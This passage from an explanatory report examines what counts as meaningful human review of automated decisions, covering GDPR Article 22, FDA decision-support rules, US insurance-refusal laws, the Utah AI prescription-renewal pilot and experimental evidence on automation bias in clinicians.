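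| Consequence of failing it | Prohibition, with three exceptions | Permission with safeguards, but a prohibition with exceptions for health data and other sensitive data | Notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |

The UK Act does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations describing cases that do or don't qualify. This power makes the test adaptable, but a future government could use it to approve fairly superficial review.

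California's definition is the most precise because it lists what the reviewer must know, do and have the power to change. But it is narrower than it first appears, because a business can rely heavily on a score without triggering the duties if a qualified person analyses it alongside the other information. An earlier draft of the regulations covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, which would have included many scores like SCHUFA's, but the California Privacy Protection Agency dropped that part in 2025. The rules cover decisions to provide or deny healthcare, although the underlying privacy law exempts much of the patient information that medical privacy laws already protect.

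### Authority and tools in practice

All these tests depend on an outsider being able to establish what a reviewer could actually do. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, examines why formal powers are a poor guide to this. It lists mistaken assumptions about human oversight, including the belief that a decision is not automated as long as a person supervises the system.

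Reviewers may also lack authority in practice, even when their job description grants it. They may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct, or feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles specialised data. Others may have no formal authority at all. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

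The EDPS also warns against assuming that reviewers have suitable tools for overriding a system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Under the rules, advisers could override the category, so a human was the decision-maker. In practice, advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and the way the system displayed its results made them hard to check against the individual case. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

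Reviewers who have the power and knowledge to intervene may still have no reason to do so. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and raised debts where the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without a proper review, under targets that rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

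The EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation by default" wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation should treat the system as if it operated alone and arrange effective oversight on that basis. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so this is advice on good practice and does not extend Article 22. Still, it sensibly places the burden on the organisation, which has the logs, the targets and the training records, while the person affected usually sees only the result.

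### The incentive to add a nominal human

If a human reviewer exempts a system from Article 22, organisations have an incentive to use the cheapest human review that regulators will accept. Suppose a lender handles 10,000 applications a month. An employee who spends ten seconds on each can approve them all in about 28 hours. At ten minutes each, the same work takes nearly 1,700 hours, or roughly ten full-time employees. If nobody checks how carefully the applications were reviewed, both arrangements exempt the lender from Article 22, and from having to explain its scoring or reconsider contested refusals.

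Wilson and colleagues identify this incentive in the GDPR and in the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. Human involvement removes the GDPR's specific protections against automated decisions, but the general rules on lawful, fair and accurate use of data still apply, so Wilson and colleagues go too far in suggesting that these decisions have no GDPR protection at all. They also quote the scholar Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies give government agencies a loophole to adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm.

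The regulators' test narrows this loophole by disqualifying a reviewer who spends ten seconds on a case, and the SCHUFA judgment can make the reviewer irrelevant by treating the score as the decision. But both depend on someone investigating, and a rejected applicant whose letter has an employee's name on it has little reason to suspect that a machine decided. A regulator can act without a complaint, but it needs records of how long reviewers spent on cases and what happened when they disagreed with the system. Article 14 of the AI Act does not create the same incentive, because its oversight duties apply to a high-risk system whether or not a person makes the final decision.

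### Three reviewers

Suppose a hospital uses a tool to screen referrals from family doctors. The tool recommends either offering the patient a specialist appointment or declining the referral, and a hospital doctor confirms each recommendation.

Dr Adler confirms every recommendation within a few seconds. She has full authority to refuse but never considers the patient's information, so she fails the EU regulators' test and California's, and almost certainly the UK's. Nobody can weigh a three-page medical history in four seconds, so a record of such approvals would be strong evidence that the tool is making the decisions. Speed alone would not prove it, because some cases take little time to judge. A doctor could reject a blank referral form at a glance, and the EDPS points out that checking that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence.

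Dr Brandt studies each referral but may overrule the tool only with a manager's consent. California's definition requires the reviewer to have the authority to make or change the decision, so Brandt does not meet it. Under the EU guidelines, too, the same person should have both authority and competence. The UK wording is looser, and a court could perhaps count Brandt and the manager together if the manager read the disputed referrals and answered promptly. The arrangement discourages disagreement, because Brandt has to talk to a superior to overrule the tool but not to accept its decision. If Brandt disagrees with the tool but decides not to raise the case, the manager never learns of it.

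Dr Costa reads the referral and writes down her own view before she opens the recommendation. If she is free to act on her view, she passes all three tests. But if she gives way whenever the recommendation differs from her view, her reading has no effect on any patient. To show meaningful involvement, the hospital would need to examine the cases where the two differ, since her overall rate of agreement would be much less informative. The EDPS reports an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers followed 95% of its recommendations. They might have done so out of justified trust or out of habit.

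Because Costa reviews each case carefully and makes a real decision, Article 22 does not apply. Her patients therefore have no right under it to express their point of view or contest the result, even if she never heard from them. Adler's patients do have the article's protection, but they can use it only if they find out that her review was empty. Meaningful involvement ensures that a person has considered the case, but that person need not hear from the patient.

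### Diagnosis and treatment

Article 22 has no exemption for medicine. *A health-conformant reading* (Van Kolfschooten, 2024) applies the SCHUFA conditions to medical AI. A diagnosis or choice of treatment significantly affects the patient, and after SCHUFA a tool's advice may count as a decision even if a clinician makes the final choice. In most cases, whether a human made the decision therefore depends on what the clinician does.

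Full automation is the easiest case to classify. Van Kolfschooten's example is an insulin system that learns a patient's habits and delivers doses without anyone's approval. In partial automation, a diagnostic system might classify clear images as positive or negative automatically and refer only the borderline ones to a doctor. The patients with clear images would then seem to receive solely automated decisions, however carefully the doctor studied the rest. It is uncertain whether a human makes the decision when a tool only assists, such as one that labels a skin lesion benign or malignant for a doctor who also examines it. The doctor is free to disagree with the label, but may follow it because of automation bias. Van Kolfschooten concludes that this question probably has to be settled case by case.

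The CT tool could move between these categories without any change to its software. A radiologist who examines the scan, considers the patient's history and signs the report has made a human decision. But if by four in the morning the same radiologist is approving drafts without opening them, those reports would count as solely automated under the regulators' test, and the hospital might be breaking Article 22 without knowing it.

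If a hospital instead sends the tool's "no bleeding" results straight to the emergency doctors, the radiologist watching the list can still correct any result, which may be enough for the AI Act. But a radiologist who never opened a patient's scan did not weigh the data in that case, and being able to intervene is probably not meaningful involvement in the decision. The emergency doctors do make a decision when they send the patient home. If they do so almost every time the tool finds nothing, a court could apply the SCHUFA reasoning and treat the tool's result as the decision. The comparison is imperfect because the CJEU was partly concerned about a gap between two separate organisations, and here one hospital is responsible for both steps.

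If Article 22 does apply, the hospital has few ways to comply. Article 22(4) prohibits automated decisions based on health data unless the patient has explicitly consented or a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in either case. The GDPR's usual grounds for using health data, such as providing medical care or protecting the life of someone who cannot consent, do not lift this prohibition. An unconscious patient with a head injury cannot consent. Van Kolfschooten argues that even a conscious patient may have little real choice, because professionals have more power than patients and there may be no alternative without AI. Unless a suitable law exists, the practical course is to have a doctor read the scan.

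The right to human intervention would help such a patient less than it might help a rejected borrower. Van Kolfschooten observes that the right applies only at the end of the process and does not entitle anyone to a human decision in place of the automated one. A bank can reconsider a loan a week later, but by the time a patient gets a second reading of a scan, a missed bleed may already have caused harm.

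## What medical rules ask of the clinician

Medical rules often call for a clinician's independent professional judgment. Clinicians exercise it by forming a view of the patient from the medical evidence and acting on that view even when software recommends something else. EU medical-device law, discussed above, deals mainly with manufacturers. American law refers to the clinician's judgment more directly, in a federal test for which software is not regulated as a medical device and in state laws on refusing to pay for treatment.

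### Software that a doctor can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including much of the software that helps doctors to diagnose and treat disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some of this software through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance whose current version dates from 29 January, explains how the agency reads the exemption. The developer must intend the software to meet all four of these criteria:

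1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, and so not to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

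The fourth criterion refers to independent judgment, but it is a test of the software's intended purpose and does not oblige a doctor to review anything. The guidance mentions usability testing in some cases, but it does not call for developers to show that doctors check the recommendations in everyday practice.

The FDA mainly asks developers for information. They should state which patient data the software uses, describe in plain language how they built and validated it, and have it flag missing or unexpected data in each patient's case. One of the FDA's examples is a tool, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the fourth criterion because the doctor cannot tell which parts of the patient's record it used, whether the validation cases were independent of the training cases, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

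The clinician also needs time. The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for an independent review and automation bias increases under pressure.

The CT tool fails the first criterion because it analyses a medical image. It also produces a specific diagnostic output for an urgent decision. Software can still be a device without analysing images. In another of the FDA's examples, the software reads only the radiologist's score from a suspected stroke patient's head CT and indicates whether to start a particular drug. It is still a device because it directs treatment and the decision is urgent.

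If the CT tool fails the test, it can still be sold, but only under device regulation, which means the provider has to satisfy the FDA about the product itself. Independent review is a condition for avoiding that regulation, so the test does not require it for the tools that most often leave doctors too little time for such a review.

A language model that suggests diagnoses is harder to classify. Suppose a doctor enters the symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results of a patient with two months of joint pain, and the model returns a ranked list of possible causes. The model meets the first two criteria as long as the doctor doesn't upload a scan or a heart trace. It also meets the third because it returns a ranked list. It would fail the third criterion if patients used it directly, because the exemption covers only recommendations to professionals. It would also fail if the hospital used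 it to raise an alarm about sepsis.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its enforcement policy for models that name a single diagnosis. The agency still reads the third criterion as excluding a specific diagnostic output, but it does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links the change to the administration's emphasis on deregulation. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that the FDA issued the revision without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

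Under the new policy, somebody has to establish that the alternatives are highly improbable. If the model does this, the doctor sees only the conclusion, which makes independent review harder. A list of alternatives would at least show the doctor what else to consider.

The fourth criterion is the hardest for a language model to meet. The guidance recommends that the doctor be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient and judge whether the underlying data represent similar patients. The developer of a general model trained on vast amounts of text would struggle to make either possible. The model can write an explanation, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. On a more lenient reading, the doctor only needs to check whether the evidence supports the diagnosis, regardless of how the model produced it. The statute's wording allows this reading, and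 the FDA accepts alternative approaches. The case for exemption is therefore reasonable if the model links each suggestion to a guideline and to the relevant findings in the patient's record, but poor if it offers only fluent text.

### Who may refuse to pay

American health insurers may check whether a patient medically needs a scan, drug or operation before paying for it, in a process called utilization review. Software can compare each request with the insurer's criteria and flag the ones to refuse, but a growing number of states allow only a clinician to refuse one.

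Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based even partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may do so. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. Any software used must rely on the same kinds of information and may not base its determination solely on group data. An insurer's written refusal of a request to the treating clinician must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

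Suppose a doctor requests an MRI scan for a patient with back pain, and the insurer's software finds that the request does not meet the criteria. The insurer would break the law if the software sent out the refusal. It would also break the law if a physician signed a batch of such refusals without opening the records, which the bill requires the physician to review and consider. A dentist's signature would presumably not meet the bill's competence requirement. Even leaving the request in a queue because the software flagged it might count as delay. The regulator can impose a penalty for each failure, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime.

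The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats these prohibitions for the insurers the department supervises, which must open their tools to inspection. Neither the bill nor the guidance sets a minimum review time, so, as under the GDPR, showing that a reviewer's role was only nominal would probably depend on the insurer's logs.

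Other states use different wording, and the differences matter when a physician agrees with the software after a brief look. Texas prohibits an automated system from making a refusal "wholly or partly", according to the American Medical Association. Nebraska's law bars AI output only when it is the sole basis for refusing, delaying or modifying care, as summarised in the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). An insurer in Nebraska could argue that the physician's brief look was a second basis. A regulator in Texas could argue that the software partly made the decision because the physician simply adopted its recommendation.

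Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139*, which takes effect in January 2027, prohibits refusals based solely on AI output unless a competent professional reviews and approves them. It expressly lets insurers use AI to speed up approvals. California's bill is less clear about approvals. It lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve requests, but one sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which, read literally, includes favourable ones.

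Since mid-2026, the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) has required an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually, "exercise independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The bill does not mention AI, and the rule applies equally to advice from a nurse and from a computer. It is an unusually clear example of a law that gives the duty of checking to one person. A director who spent ten minutes on each of 100 refusals a day would need almost 17 hours, so large insurers will presumably argue that deputies may do the reviews.

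In these laws, independence means independence from a recommendation, and the reviewer can still be the insurer's employee. The California and Arizona laws are both written on the assumption that the medical director works for the insurer, so a physician who ignores the software entirely may still feel pressure to refuse expensive treatment.

Some states also look for patterns that individual reviews would not reveal. According to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*, Washington now requires annual reports on refusals made with AI, and Maryland requires quarterly reports of adverse decisions and lets its insurance commissioner investigate significant increases.

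### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, as the first system to give a screening result for this disease without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member at a family doctor's practice photographs the patient's eyes. The system either reports more than mild disease and advises a visit to an eye specialist, or gives a negative result and advises another screening in 12 months.

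Because the system analyses images, it did not qualify for the exemption for decision support. Its supervision consists mainly of evidence gathered beforehand and limits on its use. The trial that supported its authorisation included 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The system correctly identified about 87% of people with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without. The authorisation covered only people aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. Operators need training, and the system rejects poor-quality photographs.

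With these figures, if 100 of every 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, the system would correctly refer 87 of them, along with about 90 patients without it. Specialists would examine all 177 and could overrule the system. The other 823 patients would receive a negative result, 13 of them wrongly, and no clinician would look at their photographs. A family doctor may still refer a patient who complains of blurred vision, but nobody has the job of checking the negative results. A patient whose disease was missed may have to wait a year for the next chance to detect it.

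### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether software can renew prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms of the pilot, which began in January 2026. Doctronic offers medical advice from an AI system and video appointments with doctors. The agreement runs for 12 months from signature and can be extended once by up to 12 more.

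In Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah, a patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The AI system checks a prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. If it finds a renewal appropriate under clinical guidelines, it can authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 191 drugs are permitted. Many are low-risk, but they include the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding.

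Physicians' involvement decreases over three phases:

- **Phase one:** for the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews every decision before a renewal reaches the pharmacy.
- **Phase two:** for the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
- **Phase three:** physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, and the company analyses escalated cases every quarter.

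Press accounts of these numbers vary. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would make the first phase much longer. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, which would be far weaker than the agreement requires.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the phase-one physician is a gate. In phase two, the physician reviews the decision after it is made, but the review may still help the same patient. For example, a physician who finds a mistake two days into a 90-day supply can call the patient.

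In every phase, a case can reach a physician in three ways. The system must escalate cases that fall outside the guidelines, are clinically complex or contain conflicting information. Patients can ask for a human review at any point. Pharmacists, who can see that a renewal came from an AI system, can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

The agreement also suspends some professional rules. The state will not take action over unlicensed practice when the AI system authorises a renewal within the agreed terms. It also will not discipline a clinician solely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the system handled, if the clinician relied on the system and had no direct contact with the patient. The person named on a Utah prescription may therefore have made no judgment about the patient, whereas California requires an insurer to name the professional responsible for a refusal so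 that the treating doctor can call to contest it. The waiver does not affect patients' claims for damages, which are discussed later under liability.

The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after it began. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they did not agree, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The system escalated the other 28% of requests to a physician, as TechTarget also reports. Physicians agreed with 69% of these escalations and thought the rest were overly cautious.

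The method behind the 97% figure favors the system. A single physician's approval was enough, and a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had disagreed with. A second physician might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

Even so, the remaining 3% helps show what sampling could catch in phase three. If the system renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month at that rate, about 30 would be renewals that neither physician would have approved. A 5–10% sample would include 1.5 to 3 of them on average, which might be enough over several months to reveal that the system was getting worse.

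The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing, complained in April that it had learned of the agreement late, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused a day later in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was reviewing every refill decision. That was a good answer for phase one, but the later phases remove this review. The department added that the company must demonstrate consistent safety before each new phase, and that the state can cancel the pilot at any time.

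About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The company had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most.

### Which mistakes a clinician sees

| Arrangement | Who decides | Does a clinician review the case before the decision takes effect? | Who may override |
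|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt decision support | The clinician | The software must make this possible, but the exemption does not oblige the clinician to do it | The clinician |
| Insurance refusals in California | A licensed physician or other competent professional | Yes, for every refusal | The reviewer can reject the software's finding, and the patient can file a grievance |
| Autonomous eye screening | The system | No | A specialist after a positive result; a family doctor can refer a patient despite a negative one |
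| Utah prescription renewals | A physician in phase one; later the system, except in escalated cases | Every case in phase one; only escalated cases later | A Doctronic physician, when the system, a patient or a pharmacist escalates the case |

The insurance laws require a clinician's involvement when coverage is denied. If software wrongly approves an MRI scan, it mainly costs the insurer money, but a wrong denial can harm the patient. In eye screening and the later phases in Utah, clinicians mostly see cases where the system has found a problem. The decisions that nobody reviews beforehand are the reassuring ones, negative results and renewals, which can harm the patient if they are wrong.

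Utah may soon have both approaches. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports that, from January 2027, the state's Senate Bill 319 will require a person to exercise independent medical judgment before an insurer refuses prior authorisation for treatment. If the pilot advances, software could renew a patient's blood thinner prescription without that judgment beforehand.

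Letting a system act alone is defensible if someone has tested it well enough to know how often it goes wrong, and in which direction. The trial of the eye system compared its results with a specialist centre's readings of more detailed images. Utah's pilot has so far compared the AI system with physicians who judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent stomach bleed and the system did not discover it, the physician might miss it too, and the case would count as agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, weighing the advantages against how much information doctors ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions. The state has begun an independent review of the results, which would be more informative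 if the reviewers could see those records.

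## Whether people catch the machine's errors

Rules on human oversight mostly assume that a person who reviews a system's output will remove more errors than she adds. In many experiments this has turned out to be false, and it is least likely to be true when the system is already better than the person checking it.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the CT tool gives only two answers, "bleeding" or "no bleeding", and gets a share *e* of scans wrong. A radiologist reverses a share *d* of those errors, but also wrongly reverses a share *f* of the tool's correct answers. The final error rate is the errors the radiologist missed plus the errors the radiologist introduced:

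*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps only if this total is smaller than *e*, so *d*/*f* must exceed (1 − *e*)/*e*. The table applies the formula to 1,000 scans and a radiologist who catches 40% of the tool's errors and wrongly reverses 3% of its correct answers, which makes *d*/*f* about 13.

| Tool's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review | *d*/*f* needed |
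|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 | More than 9 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 | More than 19 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 | More than 99 |

This radiologist lowers the weakest tool's error rate from 10% to 8.7% but raises the middle tool's from 5% to 5.85%. The radiologist breaks even with a tool that errs about 7% of the time. A better tool leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly reverse, so the same amount of second-guessing does more harm. If a tool were wrong once in 100 scans, a radiologist who still caught 40% of its errors would have to wrongly reverse fewer than about four in every 1,000 correct answers to improve on it.

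In practice, *d* would probably fall as well. Improvements to a tool tend to remove its obvious mistakes first. The remaining mistakes are on difficult scans, which the radiologist is also likely to get wrong. When errors are rare, the radiologist also gets less practice at spotting them and has less reason to keep looking.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a system that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and doctors who manage 80%, and asks how often such doctors could tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the diagnosis is a yes-or-no question, and the doctor and the system make their mistakes independently. A doctor who always substituted her own answer would correct 80% of the system's errors but replace 20% of its correct answers with wrong ones, raising the error rate from 10% to 20%. She can improve on the system only by overriding it selectively,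 which requires her to know when her own judgment is better.

The formula counts all errors equally, but oversight rules don't have to. A missed bleed is usually worse than a false alarm that leads to a second look. If the 20 errors caught in the middle row were all missed bleeds, and the 28.5 added were all false alarms, a hospital might still consider the review worthwhile. A fuller calculation would use separate values of *d* and *f* for each kind of error and weight them by the harm they cause. Most experiments report only overall accuracy, so they do not show whether review made people safer.

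### Wrong answers planted on purpose

To measure how many errors people catch, researchers need outputs they already know are wrong. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting what a breast image shows. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

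The last column of the table combines the published figures using the formula above. The suggestions alone had an error rate of 30% in the 40 test cases.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | Implied overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
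| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

Only the very experienced group did better than someone who accepted every suggestion, and only slightly. All three groups departed from nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions, so their problem was disagreeing with the machine in the wrong cases, not simply obeying it. Some of these departures may have mattered little, because a change of one BI-RADS category doesn't always change a patient's treatment.

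The experiment had no unaided readings, so it cannot show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have rated correctly alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included an unaided baseline. Correct advice greatly improved decisions, while incorrect advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved without help.

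A tool can also mislead by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 breast examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the median share the readers detected fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors. But it is the closest evidence on how a hurried radiologist reads a head scan that the AI hasn't flagged, and a missed bleed is the error that hospitals most want the radiologist to catch.

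*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that an AI system's false alarms affected inexperienced readers much more than very experienced ones. Nine readers assessed 20 cases with and without AI, using brain scans that show the blood vessels. Where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience protected readers much more here than in the mammography experiment, although 30 readings per group is a small basis for comparing the two.

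### People and machines combined

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

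How this second figure varied with the relative strength of the person and the machine is more informative for oversight. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but where the AI alone was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a radiologist does with the CT tool.

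In each of two tasks from one experiment, participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and the AI was right 73% of the time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging whether to trust themselves or the machine. The participants could hardly tell fake reviews from genuine ones, so they had no sound basis for choosing which of the AI's answers to reject. With an AI that is wrong 27% of the time, *d*/*f* has to exceed only 2.7, and the participants' ratio was still lower, which is consistent with this explanation.

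Most of the AI in those studies was of older kinds. In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, an update that covers 420 papers on generative AI and uses AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

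These averages are strong evidence against assuming that adding a person will improve any system, but weaker evidence about trained overseers, because many participants were students or people hired online for small tasks, and the experiments covered very different activities. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did.

### Correcting the wrong cases

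In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested what happens when people can adjust an algorithm's recommendation. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted how American teenagers had scored on a mathematics test from short profiles. For each block of five profiles, they chose between recommendations from a statistical model and from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it first.

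Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its answer, and about seven percentage points more often when they could change it. But predictions were slightly less accurate with adjustments, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 without them.

Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so rubber-stamping was not the cause. They adjusted 60% of the least accurate quarter of recommendations, compared with 64% of the rest, and made smaller changes to the least accurate ones. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed to act as an "emergency brake".

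The design gave people little chance to do better, since they had the same information as the model, no special expertise and no feedback on their answers. Review helps more when the reviewer knows something the system doesn't. A radiologist, for example, has the patient's history, which the CT tool does not analyse, and can telephone the doctor who ordered the scan. The increase in uptake is still a warning for hospitals. In-Mind notes that adding a person tends to make the public more comfortable with AI, and that this comfort is misplaced if the person doesn't improve anything.

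### Flawed advice from language models

Unlike a mark on a scan, a language model's advice can include reasons for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested whether doctors who had studied AI would recognize such advice as wrong. According to Sánchez, the trial randomly assigned 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course to receive either unmodified suggestions or suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six written cases. The physicians could choose whether to consult the model. Those who received the flawed advice reasoned less accurately.

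Training therefore did not make these physicians immune. It may still have helped, because the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that is right. Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers used it without the physicians. Nobody measured why the physicians gained so little from the model. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Newer models are stronger, so doctors reviewing their diagnoses would presumably need to be even more selective about overriding them.

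Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) obtained a better result for AI assistance in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The comparison favoured the assistant somewhat because the unaided doctors could not look anything up. The researchers' listed affiliations also include Medsys AI, which makes the system.

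When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis agreed with it in 55.8% of cases. In unaided consultations, where the system generated suggestions but did not show them, the doctors' diagnoses matched its wrong answers 38.8% of the time. The difference suggests that the doctors relied too much on the assistant, but it could be due to chance.

Doctors who had never seen the suggestion made the same mistake in 38.8% of such cases. Asking a reviewer to form an independent view before looking at the output, as Dr Costa does with her referrals, protects against being swayed by the machine, but it does not help when the evidence misleads both of them in the same way.

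### When review works

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments never told participants whether their decisions had been right. Humans and AI together tended to perform better in the experiments that did. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with better results than the human or the AI achieved alone when participants also received this feedback, and with worse results when they did not.

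Findings on explanations conflict. RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammography experiment, reports Dratsch's suggestions for reducing automation bias, which include displaying the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reasons. But in the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. An explanation may be useful only to someone who has had the chance to learn which explanations accompany mistakes, which would help explain the conflicting findings.

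These studies also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't prove that feedback causes the improvement. The idea is plausible, though, and a hospital could act on it cheaply. Radiologists on night shifts seldom hear what later happened to their patients. The hospital could send each radiologist the follow-up results for scans where they disagreed with the tool, and for a sample of those where they agreed.

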